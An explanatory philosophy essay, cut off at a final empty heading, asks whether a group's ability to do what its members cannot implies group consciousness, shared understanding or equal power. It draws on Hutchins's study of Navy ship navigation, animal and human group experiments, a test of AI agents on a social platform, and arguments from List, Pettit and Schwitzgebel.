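# What a Group's Capability Shows about Consciousness, Shared Understanding and Power

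## One capable system and three further claims about it

Organised groups can often do what none of their members could do alone, such as bring a large ship into harbour or run a large physics experiment. Philosophers of mind, epistemologists and theorists of collective decisions have asked whether such an ability shows that the group has experiences of its own, that its members understand what they are jointly doing, or that they have equal power over it. Everyday language makes these questions easy to confuse. For example, "The crew knew where they were" could refer to the team as a whole, to every sailor in it, or to the two people reading the chart.

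Navigation on a US Navy ship is a good example because we have an unusually detailed description of it. Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) reports on fieldwork he began in 1984 as a civilian psychologist in a Navy laboratory. He recorded sailors at work, transcribed what they said, and gave false names to them and their ship, a helicopter carrier he calls the *Palau*. He had also navigated racing yachts. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, disliked the book's theory but praised its account of the work and doubted that anyone unable to navigate could have written it.

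### How the ship gets its position

Most of the time one person does the navigating. Near land the calculations may come too fast for one person, as Hutchins (1993) explains in *Learning to navigate*, and a team takes over. On the *Palau* up to ten people then fix the ship's position about every three minutes. (At ten knots a ship covers half a nautical mile in that time, so a late fix is not worth much.) Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, and Toon (2014), in *Friends at last?*, describe the cycle in much the same way:

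1. Inside the pilothouse, the plotter and the bearing recorder choose landmarks and pass their names to two pelorus operators, one on each side of the ship.
2. On a signal, the pelorus operators find the landmarks through an alidade, a sight with a hairline set against a gyrocompass scale. They read off each landmark's bearing, which is its direction in degrees.
3. They report the numbers over the phone line. The recorder writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
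4. The plotter sets each bearing on a hoey, a protractor with a long arm, and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. The ship must be somewhere on that line.
5. The lines cross at the ship's position, and the plotter projects the course ahead from there. Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water.

Two lines would be enough to give a point, but the team draws three because the third helps reveal errors, as Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*. Three lines almost never meet exactly, so they form a small triangle, and a wrong bearing makes the triangle visibly larger.

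The teams need the check. Seifert and Hutchins watched real operations aboard several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, though the teams caught and corrected nearly all of the errors themselves. The corrected errors don't show in the final output, so an outsider who sees only good position fixes learns that the team is reliable but very little about how its members achieve this.

### What each person knows, and who gives orders

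The pelorus operator stands outside with a view of the shore, but for him a bearing may be just three digits on a scale. He knows what the number is for, but his job gives him little reason to think of it as a direction. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that operators therefore missed errors they could recognise. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction to draw the line. Giere, in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, points out that only the navigator and perhaps his assistant know the result until they tell the others. Even the navigator, who has an overview of the procedure from long experience, works mostly from charts and logs. Keller and Bazerman report that at any given moment no one is aware of everything going on.

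Senior sailors have more of this knowledge because sailors start with the simplest jobs, gathering readings, and move up to the jobs that process them. A plotter who sees a bad bearing has usually taken bearings himself and can guess what went wrong, whereas the new man on the alidade has never plotted anything. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a case summary from the University of St Andrews, notes that the work areas are also close together, so a senior sailor can watch a junior's work and take it over.

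Orders follow rank. The navigator and his assistant supervise the cycle and give orders to the helmsman. Giere thinks the navigator's higher rank helps the system run smoothly, since he must be able to tell the people taking sightings what to do. The navigator answers to the pilot and the captain. Lower down, Toon retells how Chief Richards orders a sailor named Smith to watch the fathometer (the depth gauge) and report when the water is less than 20 fathoms deep. Smith's rank does not allow him to give Richards a task in return. Bruno Latour, writing in Keller and Bazerman's symposium, quotes Hutchins's description of individual sailors on watch, who "consent to have their behavior constrained" by others.

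### Three claims, and the words in them

Suppose we know only that this system can fix the ship's position. Someone might go on to claim any of the following:

- *The experience claim.* The system as a whole has experiences of its own, over and above those of the sailors.
- *The understanding claim.* Each member of the team understands the whole procedure.
- *The equal-power claim.* The members have equal power over what the team does.

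None of these claims follows from the team's ability to fix the ship's position. The *Palau* is itself a counterexample to the claims about understanding and power, because the team fixes the position even though its junior members need not grasp the whole procedure and its members plainly do not have equal power. The claim about experience has no such counterexample, since nobody has shown that the ship lacks experiences, but no step leads from fixing positions to having experiences.

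The *system* here is the organised arrangement of people and equipment: sailors, instruments, charts and rules of procedure. The *group* is just the people. A *capability* is what a system can reliably accomplish under stated conditions, whatever happens inside it. The *Palau*'s capability is, roughly, to produce a good fix every three minutes when the ship is near land, with landmarks in sight and a working gyrocompass.

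A *participant* is a person, animal or artificial agent whose activity contributes to what the system does. The recorder is a participant, while the alidade is only a part of the system. It is harder to say whether a ship's boiler technician takes part in fixing its position. One chief boiler technician told Hutchins that in 21 years on Navy ships he had never been on deck for an arrival or a departure. Giere applies a useful test to a particle accelerator: the system includes whatever affects the particular output, but not what merely makes it possible to have an output. By that test, the boiler technician belongs to the system that moves the ship but not to the one that locates it, because his steam doesn't affect where the lines cross.

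*Phenomenal consciousness* is experience. A subject has it if there is something it is like to be that subject, as there is something it is like to stand on the wing of the bridge in a cold wind and see a tower slide behind the hairline. *Access consciousness* is purely functional. It is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. The recorder who has just heard a bearing has access to it in this sense because he can repeat it, write it down and object if it sounds wrong.

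Access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness regularly occur together in waking people, but the team on the bridge might have the first without the second. The position on the chart is available for planning the next turn, informing the officer in charge of the ship's movement, and steering. One could therefore argue that the team as a whole has access to its position, and still not know whether there is anything it is like to be the team. The experience claim concerns only phenomenal consciousness. It also goes beyond the claim that the system thinks, which is itself in dispute. Button held that one could remove the cognitive vocabulary from Hutchins's description without harming it, while Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, called distributed cognition a way of looking that makes no empirical claims. Giere calls the ship a cognitive system but sees no need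 to attribute a mind to it.

*Understanding* means grasping how the parts of a matter depend on one another well enough to explain it and to say what would happen if something changed. Being able to carry out the steps is not enough. Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice who had to work out at noon how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour at 1600. The ship was directly west of the harbour entrance. He measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the entrance. A more experienced sailor saw at once that this could not be right.

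To see why, suppose the ship is already one hour out. It has four hours left and needs one of them to get home from where it is. It can use half of the remaining three to go further west, so it should turn after an hour and a half. The novice's point lies three hours further west, so the ship would get there at 1500 and reach harbour at 1900. The novice could use the dividers and read the scale, but he had not seen how the time out and the time back depend on each other.

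A whole team can be in a similar position for a while. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, studied what happened when a breakdown disabled an important piece of navigational equipment as a ship was entering harbour. After some chaos the team settled into a new and stable way of dividing the work. Hutchins allows that conscious reflection produced parts of the solution. But he argues that the new division of labour came from individuals adjusting to what was in front of them, and that the organisation had found the solution before any participant had. "Found" is his interpretation, and a sceptic could just say that the sailors stumbled into a good arrangement. On either description the team was doing something that worked before anyone on it could have explained the arrangement. (Logicians have formal notions of what a group knows, but none of them is needed to see this.)

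*Influence* is the degree to which a participant's input changes what the group does. The pelorus operator has considerable influence, because a one-degree error in his bearing on a landmark two nautical miles away puts the plotter's line about 65 metres from where it should be. *Control* is the ability to set or change the group's rules, tasks, membership or aims. Richards exercised control when he gave Smith a new task.

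Influence and control can belong to different people. In an ordinary cycle, the pelorus operator helps determine where the lines cross but has no say over whether anyone draws them. The captain has a great deal of say over what the team does but may contribute nothing to the fix. People ashore also have some control, because naval regulations and standard training shape the routine in advance. "Equal power" can therefore mean equal influence or equal control. Theorists have proposed measures of power, but none is needed to see that control on the *Palau* is unequal.

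### From whole to part, and from part to whole

People often draw these conclusions because they commit the *fallacy of division*, which is to assume that what is true of a whole must be true of each part. The team can produce a fix every three minutes, but no one person could do all the sightings and plotting in that time. The understanding claim usually appeals to people because they make the same mistake, inferring that each member of the crew knows how to find the ship's position because the crew as a whole does.

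The *fallacy of composition* goes in the other direction, from the members to the group. An example is "every sailor weighs less than 150 kilograms, so the crew weighs less than 150 kilograms." The error is obvious there, but "every member of the team is conscious, so the team is conscious" has the same form.

We can sometimes infer a property of the parts from the whole, or of the whole from the parts. If a ship is moving at ten knots, so is everybody sitting still aboard it. If every plate of the hull is steel, the hull is steel. Such inferences need a premise about how the property of the whole depends on the properties of the parts, and we have one for speed and for steel. The dependence differs from property to property. The weights of the parts add up, passengers share the ship's speed, and a capability like fixing a position depends on how the parts are arranged and connected. It is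 not at all obvious which of these properties, if any, experience resembles.

This objection shows that the argument from the team's conscious members is bad, but the team might still be conscious. The objection also applies to the sceptic who argues that nothing experiences the whole approach to the harbour because no sailor does. This is composition again, with a negative property. The same reasoning would imply that people don't understand English, since presumably no single neuron does.

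Everyone's contribution is necessary for the fix, but that does not show that everyone has equal power. The pelorus operators, for example, are indispensable and also take orders.

### What "implies" can mean

People who disagree about whether a capability implies something further sometimes mean different things by "implies". It helps to separate three meanings, and the navigation team's work contains an example of each.

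The strongest is *logical entailment*, which means that if the premise is true, the conclusion cannot be false. For example, two lines on a flat chart that are not parallel must cross at exactly one point. One counterexample refutes a claim of entailment. The manual chapter *Piloting* mentions that on civilian vessels the navigator must often take the bearings and plot them himself. So a lone navigator who understands the whole procedure can fix a ship's position, and so can a team whose pelorus operators think only about digits. The ability they share therefore cannot entail anything that is true of only one of them.

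A weaker sense is a *regular connection in nature*. A working gyrocompass settles on true north because of how spinning bodies behave on a turning planet, though imagining one that doesn't involves no contradiction. Experience may go with certain kinds of organisation in the same way. Philosophers call a statement of which functional or physical conditions go with experience a *bridge principle*, and anyone who infers the ship's experience from its capability in this way has to state and defend one. The *Palau* is already a counterexample to an exceptionless connection between capability and shared understanding or equal power, though a looser tendency could still exist across many teams.

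The weakest sense is *evidence*. A premise is evidence for a conclusion if it makes the conclusion even slightly more probable. A small triangle on the chart is evidence that the three bearings are right, but it is not proof, because errors can offset one another and leave a small triangle in the wrong place.

Evidence is probably the sense that most people have in mind when they are impressed by a capable group, so it is worth putting numbers on it. Take the understanding claim, and suppose that before seeing a team at work we give it a probability of 0.10. Suppose that a team whose members all understand the procedure has a 0.9 chance of being able to fix the position reliably, and that a team without such understanding has a 0.6 chance. These are illustrative figures and not measurements, but there is some reason to make the first larger than the second. Seifert and Hutchins expected that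 pelorus operators who thought of bearings as directions would catch more of their own errors. (They also saw a cost, since an operator who knows what the reading ought to be may see what he expects.)

Now we learn that the team is capable. Bayes's rule gives:

P(all understand | capable) = (0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14

Among a thousand hypothetical teams, there are 100 in which everyone understands the procedure, and 90 of those are capable. In the other 900, at least one person doesn't understand it, but 540 of those teams are capable anyway. That makes 630 capable teams, and everyone understands the procedure in only 90 of them, or one in seven. A team's capability is therefore some evidence that everyone understands, raising the probability from 0.10 to about 0.14.

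The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, which here is 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5. If the chance of success without shared understanding were also 0.9, the capability would be no evidence and the probability would stay at 0.10. For the probability to rise from 0.10 to 0.50, that chance would have to be as low as 0.1. A team's success is therefore weaker evidence of shared understanding when there are more ways to succeed without it.

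Each of the other two claims needs its own ratio. If phones, charts and trained sailors would produce the same fixes whether or not the system had experiences, then the ratio for the experience claim is 1 and good navigation is no evidence either way. Someone who thinks experience helps produce such performances would assign a higher ratio, but needs to explain how it helps. For the claim of equal power, the ratio could be below 1. If Giere is right that the difference in rank helps the system run smoothly, then a smooth run is slight evidence against equality, at least in teams organised like this one.

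Watching the team succeed again and again doesn't help much either. Once we know that the team is reliable, the next good fix is about as likely whether or not its members understand the procedure, so it adds almost no evidence. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the odds by 1.5 for each of ten good fixes, which would raise the probability from 0.10 to about 0.87.

We would learn more about whether everyone understands the procedure by asking each member what would happen to the triangle if one bearing were ten degrees off. Suppose the probability that they all answer correctly is 0.9 if everyone understands the procedure and 0.05 if somebody does not, and that the team's reliability does not change these probabilities. If they all answer correctly, the probability that everyone understands rises from 0.14 to 0.75.

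## When an ability belongs to the group rather than its members

If ten people each paint a fence, the ten fences are evidence only of the painters' individual abilities. The *Palau*'s navigation team seems different, because near land no single sailor could produce its position fixes. When philosophers and scientists credit an ability to a group itself, they usually mean one or more of three things: the group outperforms its best member, its performance depends on how the members interact, or it keeps the ability when new members replace old ones.

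A group can outperform its best member with hardly any interaction. Suppose three people each have a 0.7 chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of one another. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

With eleven such people, the figure is about 0.92. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. The three people don't need to meet, as long as somebody counts their votes.

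According to Theiner's *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition*, honeybees choosing a nest site get part of their success this way. Each scout can judge a site, though imperfectly, and pooling many judgements cancels out errors. Golden shiners, a small schooling fish, are a purer case of interaction. They prefer shade, but a single fish does only slightly better than chance at staying in a moving dark patch, because it can only slow down where it is dark. Shiners also stay close to their neighbours. When a few slow down in the shade, the rest of the shoal swings round towards them, so the shoal can follow the patch even though no fish detects the direction in which the light is changing. Larger shoals follow it more accurately.

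The philosopher William Wimsatt made the idea of dependence on interaction more exact. He calls a property of a whole aggregative if it stays the same when we rearrange the parts or take the whole apart and put it back together, and changes only in amount when we add more parts. A crew's total weight is aggregative, but its ability to fix a position is not, because the same ten people might produce no usable fix if the plotter and the novice on the alidade swapped jobs. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) rely on Wimsatt's account in *Recognizing group cognition* when they argue that groups have cognitive abilities beyond the sum of their members'.

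Ants show most clearly how a group's ability can persist while its members change. Longhorn crazy ants carry large pieces of food home together, and *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) describes how carriers constantly let go and unattached ants take their places while the load keeps moving. Human groups are often less robust. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Ludwig discusses groups that assemble radios, whose members remember different steps and know whom to ask about the rest. Groups that learned the task together do better than groups of people who trained separately, so replacing a member weakens the group even if the newcomer is just as skilled. Persistence is therefore a matter of degree, and a group can have a real ability that depends on its particular members.

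### Beating the best member, and a test with AI agents

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, turned the comparison with the best member into a formal definition. A group has collective intelligence when

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is what member i produces alone when given task x, I is the way the members interact, and g is what the group produces. Li and colleagues add that the group must manage this without a predefined hierarchy or protocol. They were asking whether artificial agents left to themselves would become collectively intelligent. The team on the *Palau* would not meet this condition, since it follows Navy procedure.

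The formula is ambiguous because its inequality could apply to each question or to total scores. Suppose three people face ninety questions and each knows the answers to a different thirty. A group that always recognised which member was right would score 90, while each member alone would score 30. But the group would not do better on any single question than the member who knew the answer. It therefore has a lot of collective intelligence if we compare total scores, but none if we compare question by question. Li and colleagues compare scores over whole sets of questions, which seems the more sensible reading.

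The researchers ran their test on MoltBook, a social media platform where more than two million AI agents post, comment and vote. They added their own agents that looked like ordinary participants, posted a task and then stayed out of the discussion.

The hardest task used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Two models that commonly power agents on MoltBook, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly alone. On the platform, at least one comment gave the correct answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%. These rates were so low mainly because 98.4% of the posts got no comments.

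At least one agent commented on the other 35 questions. A commenter got four of them right and the discussion as a whole got three, while the two models alone got five and seven. These differences are too small to mean much. In another comparison in the paper, GPT-5.2 alone got only three of the same 35 right. Li and colleagues also gave the discussions, with any explicit answers removed, to nine models as extra reading. Three did better, five did worse and one stayed the same.

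The easier tasks help to explain the failure:

| Task | Posts | Posts with no outside reply | Outside replies | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine facts from several comments to solve a school arithmetic problem | 103 | 93 | 17 | 11 |
| Read the last number in a thread and post the next one | 50 | 35 | 17 | 6 |

Twelve of the 17 agents' replies on the arithmetic problems attempted a solution, and only one of those was wrong. So the agents could generally combine other agents' information when they tried. Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers alone do not produce collective intelligence, and the results support that. But the results don't show what the same agents could do if they had a reason to answer, since nobody on MoltBook had to reply. Threads elsewhere on the platform also rarely went beyond one round of replies, so the lack of response wasn't limited to the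 researchers' posts.

### Ants and people with the same puzzle

A group is usually hard to compare with its members because they face different problems. A neuron, for example, never has to do what a brain does. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* therefore recommends puzzles that animals can attempt alone or together. It suggests longhorn crazy ants as a model because they pull small loads alone and large ones in teams through similar tight passages.

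*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, by Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (December 2024), compares individuals with groups in both species. The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* describes the task as a real-life version of the "piano movers puzzle", a classic robotics problem about moving an awkward object through a confined space. Participants had to move a T-shaped object through two narrow gaps between three chambers. The researchers built the puzzle in different sizes. Ants tried it alone, in groups of about 7 and in groups of about 80, while people tried it alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. The people pulled on handles with force meters, to imitate the way ants grip a load. Some of the human groups were not allowed to speak or gesture and wore masks and sunglasses, which brought their communication closer to that of ants.

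Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* reports that ants did better at the puzzle in groups, while people did better alone. Large groups of ants kept going in one direction for longer, which Dreyer and colleagues call collective memory, and this helped them avoid repeating mistakes. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that human groups performed about as well as their average member when they could communicate, and worse than individuals when they couldn't. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told SciTechDaily that for ants "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But he also told Nautilus that a single person finds the puzzle easier than a big group of ants does, so an ability that belongs to a group can still be modest.

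I would be wrong to infer from one puzzle that human groups add nothing in general.

A person can see the whole maze and plan a route, so someone working alone has most of what is needed, and a group adds little except disagreement. An ant next to the load cannot see the whole maze.

The ants' "memory" also has a fairly simple explanation. A newly attached ant knows where the nest is and pulls towards it. After about ten seconds, it only senses which way the load is moving and pulls that way. The load therefore keeps its direction even after the ant that set it has gone. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) traces another ability to the same two forces. When an obstacle blocks the way to the nest, the group starts to swing from side to side along it, which tends to carry the load round the end. The two forces are enough to produce the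 swinging, so no ant has to sense the obstacle.

### Is there such a thing as a group's general intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor called general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. In two studies, they gave various tasks to 699 people working in groups of two to five. In the first study, with 40 groups of three, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in performance. It also predicted how well a group would then play checkers against a computer better than the members' average or highest intelligence scores did. Groups scored higher on the factor if their members were good at reading other people's feelings and took more equal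 turns at speaking.

*Smart Groups of Smart People* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reported a very different result from three studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed earlier data and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak. *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) then pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found a robust factor, and how a group worked together predicted that factor better than the members' skills did. This is by far the largest body of data, but Woolley also worked on it, so it isn't an independent replication.

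The existence of a factor would not by itself show that the ability belongs to the group. If every group scored exactly the average of its members' individual scores on every task, groups of clever people would do well at everything and a strong factor would appear, but no group would ever beat its best member. Bates and Gupta's view is close to this. The main disagreement is therefore about where the factor comes from. The pooled data favour interaction between members, but they don't rule out a large contribution from individual ability.

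### Acting together and being an agent

Two friends who carry a piano upstairs act jointly, but it would be odd to say that a third agent carried it. Ludwig explains the difference by looking at what such sentences mean. "We lifted a piano" can mean that each of us lifted one on a separate occasion:

For each of us, there is a piano-lifting of which that person is an agent.

Or it can mean that we did it together:

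There is a piano-lifting of which each of us is an agent.

The two versions differ only in the order of "each" and "there is". The second requires one event with several agents, but no agent besides the people themselves. If they act together intentionally, each must also intend to do their part in a shared plan. Flanagan (2018) notes that everyone wants the shared activity in theorists' usual examples, such as volunteers painting a house or a couple out for a walk. He thinks this unanimity is sufficient for group action but not necessary.

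Group agency is more demanding. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit count something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it to change them, and the capacity to act on both. A group agent is a group whose organisation gives it such states of its own. These are functional beliefs and aims, and the definition does not require the group to experience anything.

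The *discursive dilemma* is the standard reason not to say that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. Suppose three judges must decide whether a woman is liable for breach of contract. The law makes her liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain act and she did it.

| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did she do it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
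| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by accepting both conditions for liability and rejecting liability. The court could vote only on the conclusion and find her not liable, but then a majority would reject each possible ground for that verdict. Or it could vote on the two conditions and draw the conclusion from the results, which would make her liable although two of the three judges think she isn't.

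A group's decision can even contradict the view of every member. Suppose liability requires three conditions, and each of three judges thinks a different one is unmet. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the court finds the defendant liable although every judge believes she is not.

A better way of counting votes does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent opinions on connected questions like these, give all members equal weight, treat all the questions alike, and always produce complete and consistent judgements. To be consistent, a group must sometimes settle a question in a way that its members' opinions on that question do not determine. List and Pettit regard a group with a suitable procedure for doing this as a real agent with its own judgements.

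Being a group agent is different from being capable. A court could be a group agent by this definition and still give worse rulings than its best judge would. The shiners track the shade very well as a shoal, but that explanation doesn't require the shoal to have a belief about where the shade is.

### Does a capable group think?

Some philosophers go further and argue from what groups can do to cognition in the group itself. The argument, as Theiner, Allen and Goldstone develop it, runs roughly as follows:

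1. A group solves a problem that its members could not solve alone, or not so well.
2. It does this through its organisation, and not just by adding up individual contributions.
3. If the same process went on in one person's head, we would call it cognitive.
4. So the group is carrying out a cognitive process.

One might then add a fifth step, that the group itself knows or remembers things.

Hutchins defended something like the conclusion in step 4 for the navigation team. He treated the whole fix cycle as a computation with different properties from the individual sailors' thinking. Theiner and colleagues prefer to argue about particular abilities, such as memory and problem solving, instead of first defining cognition in general. They do not extend the claim to consciousness. They also think their opponents bear the burden of explaining why cognition should be "stuck" at one level of organisation.

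Giere accepts step 4 but goes no further. In *Distributed Cognition without Distributed Knowing* (2007), he argues that a distributed cognitive system, such as a laboratory, need not itself know anything or be conscious. The people in it know the result, and the instruments and the division of labour explain how they came to know it.

Krist Vaesen objected in 2011 that this position was unstable. He argued that if cognition is distributed over people and instruments, Giere should not treat the people as special, and that by doing so Giere had kept the old picture of individual cognition. Giere replied that distributed cognition is centred on humans without being confined to them. Instruments can be part of the process, but only people have knowledge and aims. That seems coherent, because a process can extend over many things without each of its results belonging to all of them. A pelorus,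 for example, helps produce knowledge without knowing anything. But Vaesen's objection shows that Giere needs a reason for attributing knowledge only to people, and calling cognition "distributed" does not provide one.

Ludwig rejects the move from step 3 to step 4, which relies on what Theiner and colleagues call the *social parity principle*. This principle says that if a group carries out a process that we would accept as cognitive if it happened in the head, then the group performs that cognitive process. Ludwig asks what counts as the same process. If it is enough that the same inputs lead to the same outputs, the principle is false, because whether something is thinking depends partly on what happens in between. If the details in between must also match, we already need to know whether those details are cognitive, and imagining them inside a head does not help.

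He makes the point with a task in which people in a network each choose a colour and try not to match their neighbours. A single person might solve it by picturing the network and noticing that two alternating colours will do. The group can solve it without needing to picture the network, because people look at their neighbours and keep changing colour until no colours clash.

Another disputed example involves no joint attempt. People crossing a lawn tend to follow the tracks of earlier walkers, and the resulting paths can come close to the shortest network joining all the buildings. Theiner and colleagues say that the walkers as a group solve a hard mathematical problem. Ludwig replies that nobody set the problem or was trying to solve it. Whatever paths appeared, we could think of some goal they happened to satisfy.

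Ludwig imagines a problem that takes three lifetimes to solve. One person works on it until she dies, a second continues from her notes, and a third finishes it. Together they solved a problem that none of them could have solved alone, but there was never a time when all three existed, so it is hard to see whose thinking the group's thinking would have been. The example is effective against step 1 taken by itself. It is less effective against claims about teams whose members constantly respond to one another, the kind of group that defenders of group cognition mostly have in mind.

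Ludwig claims only that performances like these give us no reason to believe in group minds, not that they are impossible. He also objects that Theiner and colleagues never take a psychological mechanism that we can describe independently and show it at work in both individuals and groups. Later work tries to do this. Goldstone and Theiner (2017), in *The Multiple Interactive Levels of Cognition (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, discuss lateral inhibition, in which competing options suppress one another until one wins, as a mechanism found at more than one level. Theiner mentions mathematical models that fit both how insect colonies choose a nest and how a primate's visual cortex judges the direction of motion. This is better evidence than a list of impressive performances, but it leaves open whether any state of the colony represents something to the colony, which is what Ludwig means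 by cognition.

Wilson (2001), in *Group-Level Cognition*, distinguishes the claim that groups have a psychology from the more modest *social manifestation thesis*, on which individuals may have some abilities that they exercise only in groups. A sailor's skill at taking bearings on command is arguably one such ability. Much of the evidence for group minds fits the more modest thesis equally well.

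### A causal test for a collective agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, avoid the argument about inner states by asking only whether treating a group as one agent predicts what it does. Their test compares two causal models. The detailed model contains every member. The simpler one replaces a set of members with a single decision-maker that acts rationally to maximise some utility. The group counts as a collective agent if the two models agree, both when we leave the situation alone and when we change it. In simplified notation:

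P(τ(V) after change y in the detailed model) = P(V\* after change ω(y) in the simple model)

V stands for the variables in the detailed model and V\* for those in the simple one. τ translates outcomes between the two models, and ω translates changes. For instance, we might change some members' preferences, work out what the group does, and check whether the imagined single agent does the same when we change its preferences to match.

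Without a further condition, anything would pass the test, because anything maximises a utility that never varies. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in some circumstances. They also prove that, under certain technical conditions, members whose policies never respond to anything cannot together form a non-trivial agent.

Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the actual reward. Neither part maximises the reward, but the two together can validly be modelled as a single agent that does. This explains how the system can have an incentive to manipulate its surroundings even though the usual analysis finds no such incentive in either part alone. The surroundings affect the reward, which the combined agent maximises.

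Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They tested whether treating each country as an agent helped predict the effect of changing citizens' preferences. Under a voting system that charges people for the costs their votes impose on others, this reduced the prediction error by 95.0% compared with assuming that nothing would change. It reduced the error by 88.6% when the median vote decided, but increased it by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided. Some of that last failure may be due to the random choice itself, which no model could predict. The method also assumed that changes in citizens' preferences would affect only one part of a country's utility, which the researchers knew to be true only for the system with charges.

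## The argument that some groups are conscious

A group such as a court can be an agent without having any experiences. Whether any group has experiences is a separate question, and people who discuss it often mean different things by "collective consciousness."

### Similar feelings, a sense of "we", and one further subject

Suppose a ship's steering fails near the harbour entrance and all ten people on the bridge are afraid. "The bridge was afraid" may mean only that each of the ten people felt a similar fear, which they could also have done on ten different ships.

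The sailors may also experience the emergency as something they face together. Each thinks "we are in trouble" and takes the others to be thinking the same. This sense of "we" is still part of each sailor's own experience, and it can be mistaken. If the others have left without telling him, the last man at the chart table may go on feeling that "we" are dealing with the emergency.

The experience claim requires a subject other than the ten sailors, with a unified experience of its own. The pelorus operator feels the cold wind and sees the tower within a single experience, and the group would need something comparable. If the sailors only have similar feelings and a sense of "we", there are still ten streams of experience, whereas the experience claim adds an eleventh. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses this count in *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019) to separate mild views of group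 consciousness from the radical view that N people can have N + 1 streams.

Schwitzgebel was responding to Philip Pettit's article "Consciousness Incorporated" (2018). Pettit accepts some form of group consciousness, which he hopes is substantial enough to interest philosophers without being too "challenging and mysterious". Schwitzgebel found it unclear whether this form included phenomenal consciousness, partly because the two use the vocabulary differently.

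A group can gain something by becoming an incorporated agent, even if it doesn't gain an eleventh stream of consciousness. The members set up a procedure for reaching judgements in the group's name, then speak and act on those judgements even when they personally disagree. A judge who thinks the defendant is not liable may have to write a ruling that the defendant is liable. The court can then report its judgement and act on it, so it arguably has access consciousness. The court may also notice that two of its rulings conflict and revise one. But all of this noticing could happen in the judges' minds, with help from the files, so none of it is a reason to think there is another conscious subject.

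Counting streams also assumes that there is always a definite number of them. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) describe a mind, modelled on one in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, that falls somewhere between a group of communicating individuals and a single mind spread over many bodies. They argue that it is neither determinately one subject nor determinately many. Ordinary crews are not obviously like this, since ten sailors are plainly at least ten subjects.

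### From rabbits to the United States

The best-known recent argument that an actual group has a further stream of experience comes from Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. Materialism here is the view that people are conscious because the matter they are made of is organised in the right way. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Rabbits are conscious.
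2. Aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious even if their bodies worked very differently from ours.
3. They would still be conscious if their parts were scattered in space.
4. They would still be conscious if some of their parts were conscious too.
5. The United States has the features that materialists usually give as the reason why such beings are conscious, and has them to at least the degree that a rabbit does.

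Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. By "the United States" he means a concrete thing with people as some or all of its parts, and by "conscious" he means that it has experiences of its own, in addition to theirs.

The example of rabbits is meant to lower the standard of intelligence, so that a country might be much less intelligent than a person and still qualify as conscious. The aliens are included to remove the requirement of a body like ours.

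Schwitzgebel argues from how the United States is organised, rather than from impressive results such as landing people on the moon. He says that even an enormous download would presumably not be conscious, because the information also has to be organised in the service of flexible, goal-directed behaviour. The aliens' behaviour is our reason for thinking they are conscious, but a materialist then has to say what about their organisation makes them conscious, and the argument works only if the United States has that too. Someone who rejects materialism can accept everything Schwitzgebel says about the organisation of the United States and still reject the conclusion that it is conscious.

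A materialist could also find each step likely but the conclusion unlikely. Suppose they give each of the five steps a probability of 0.85, assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five are true is 0.85⁵, or about 0.44. With 0.95 for each step, it is about 0.77. These illustrative figures are only minimums for the conclusion's probability, because the United States could be conscious even if one of the steps is false. Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has given grounds for believing the conclusion, a challenge to materialists to find a better theory, or a reason to distrust theories of mind that try to cover every possible being.

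### Rabbits, aliens and a nation wired like a brain

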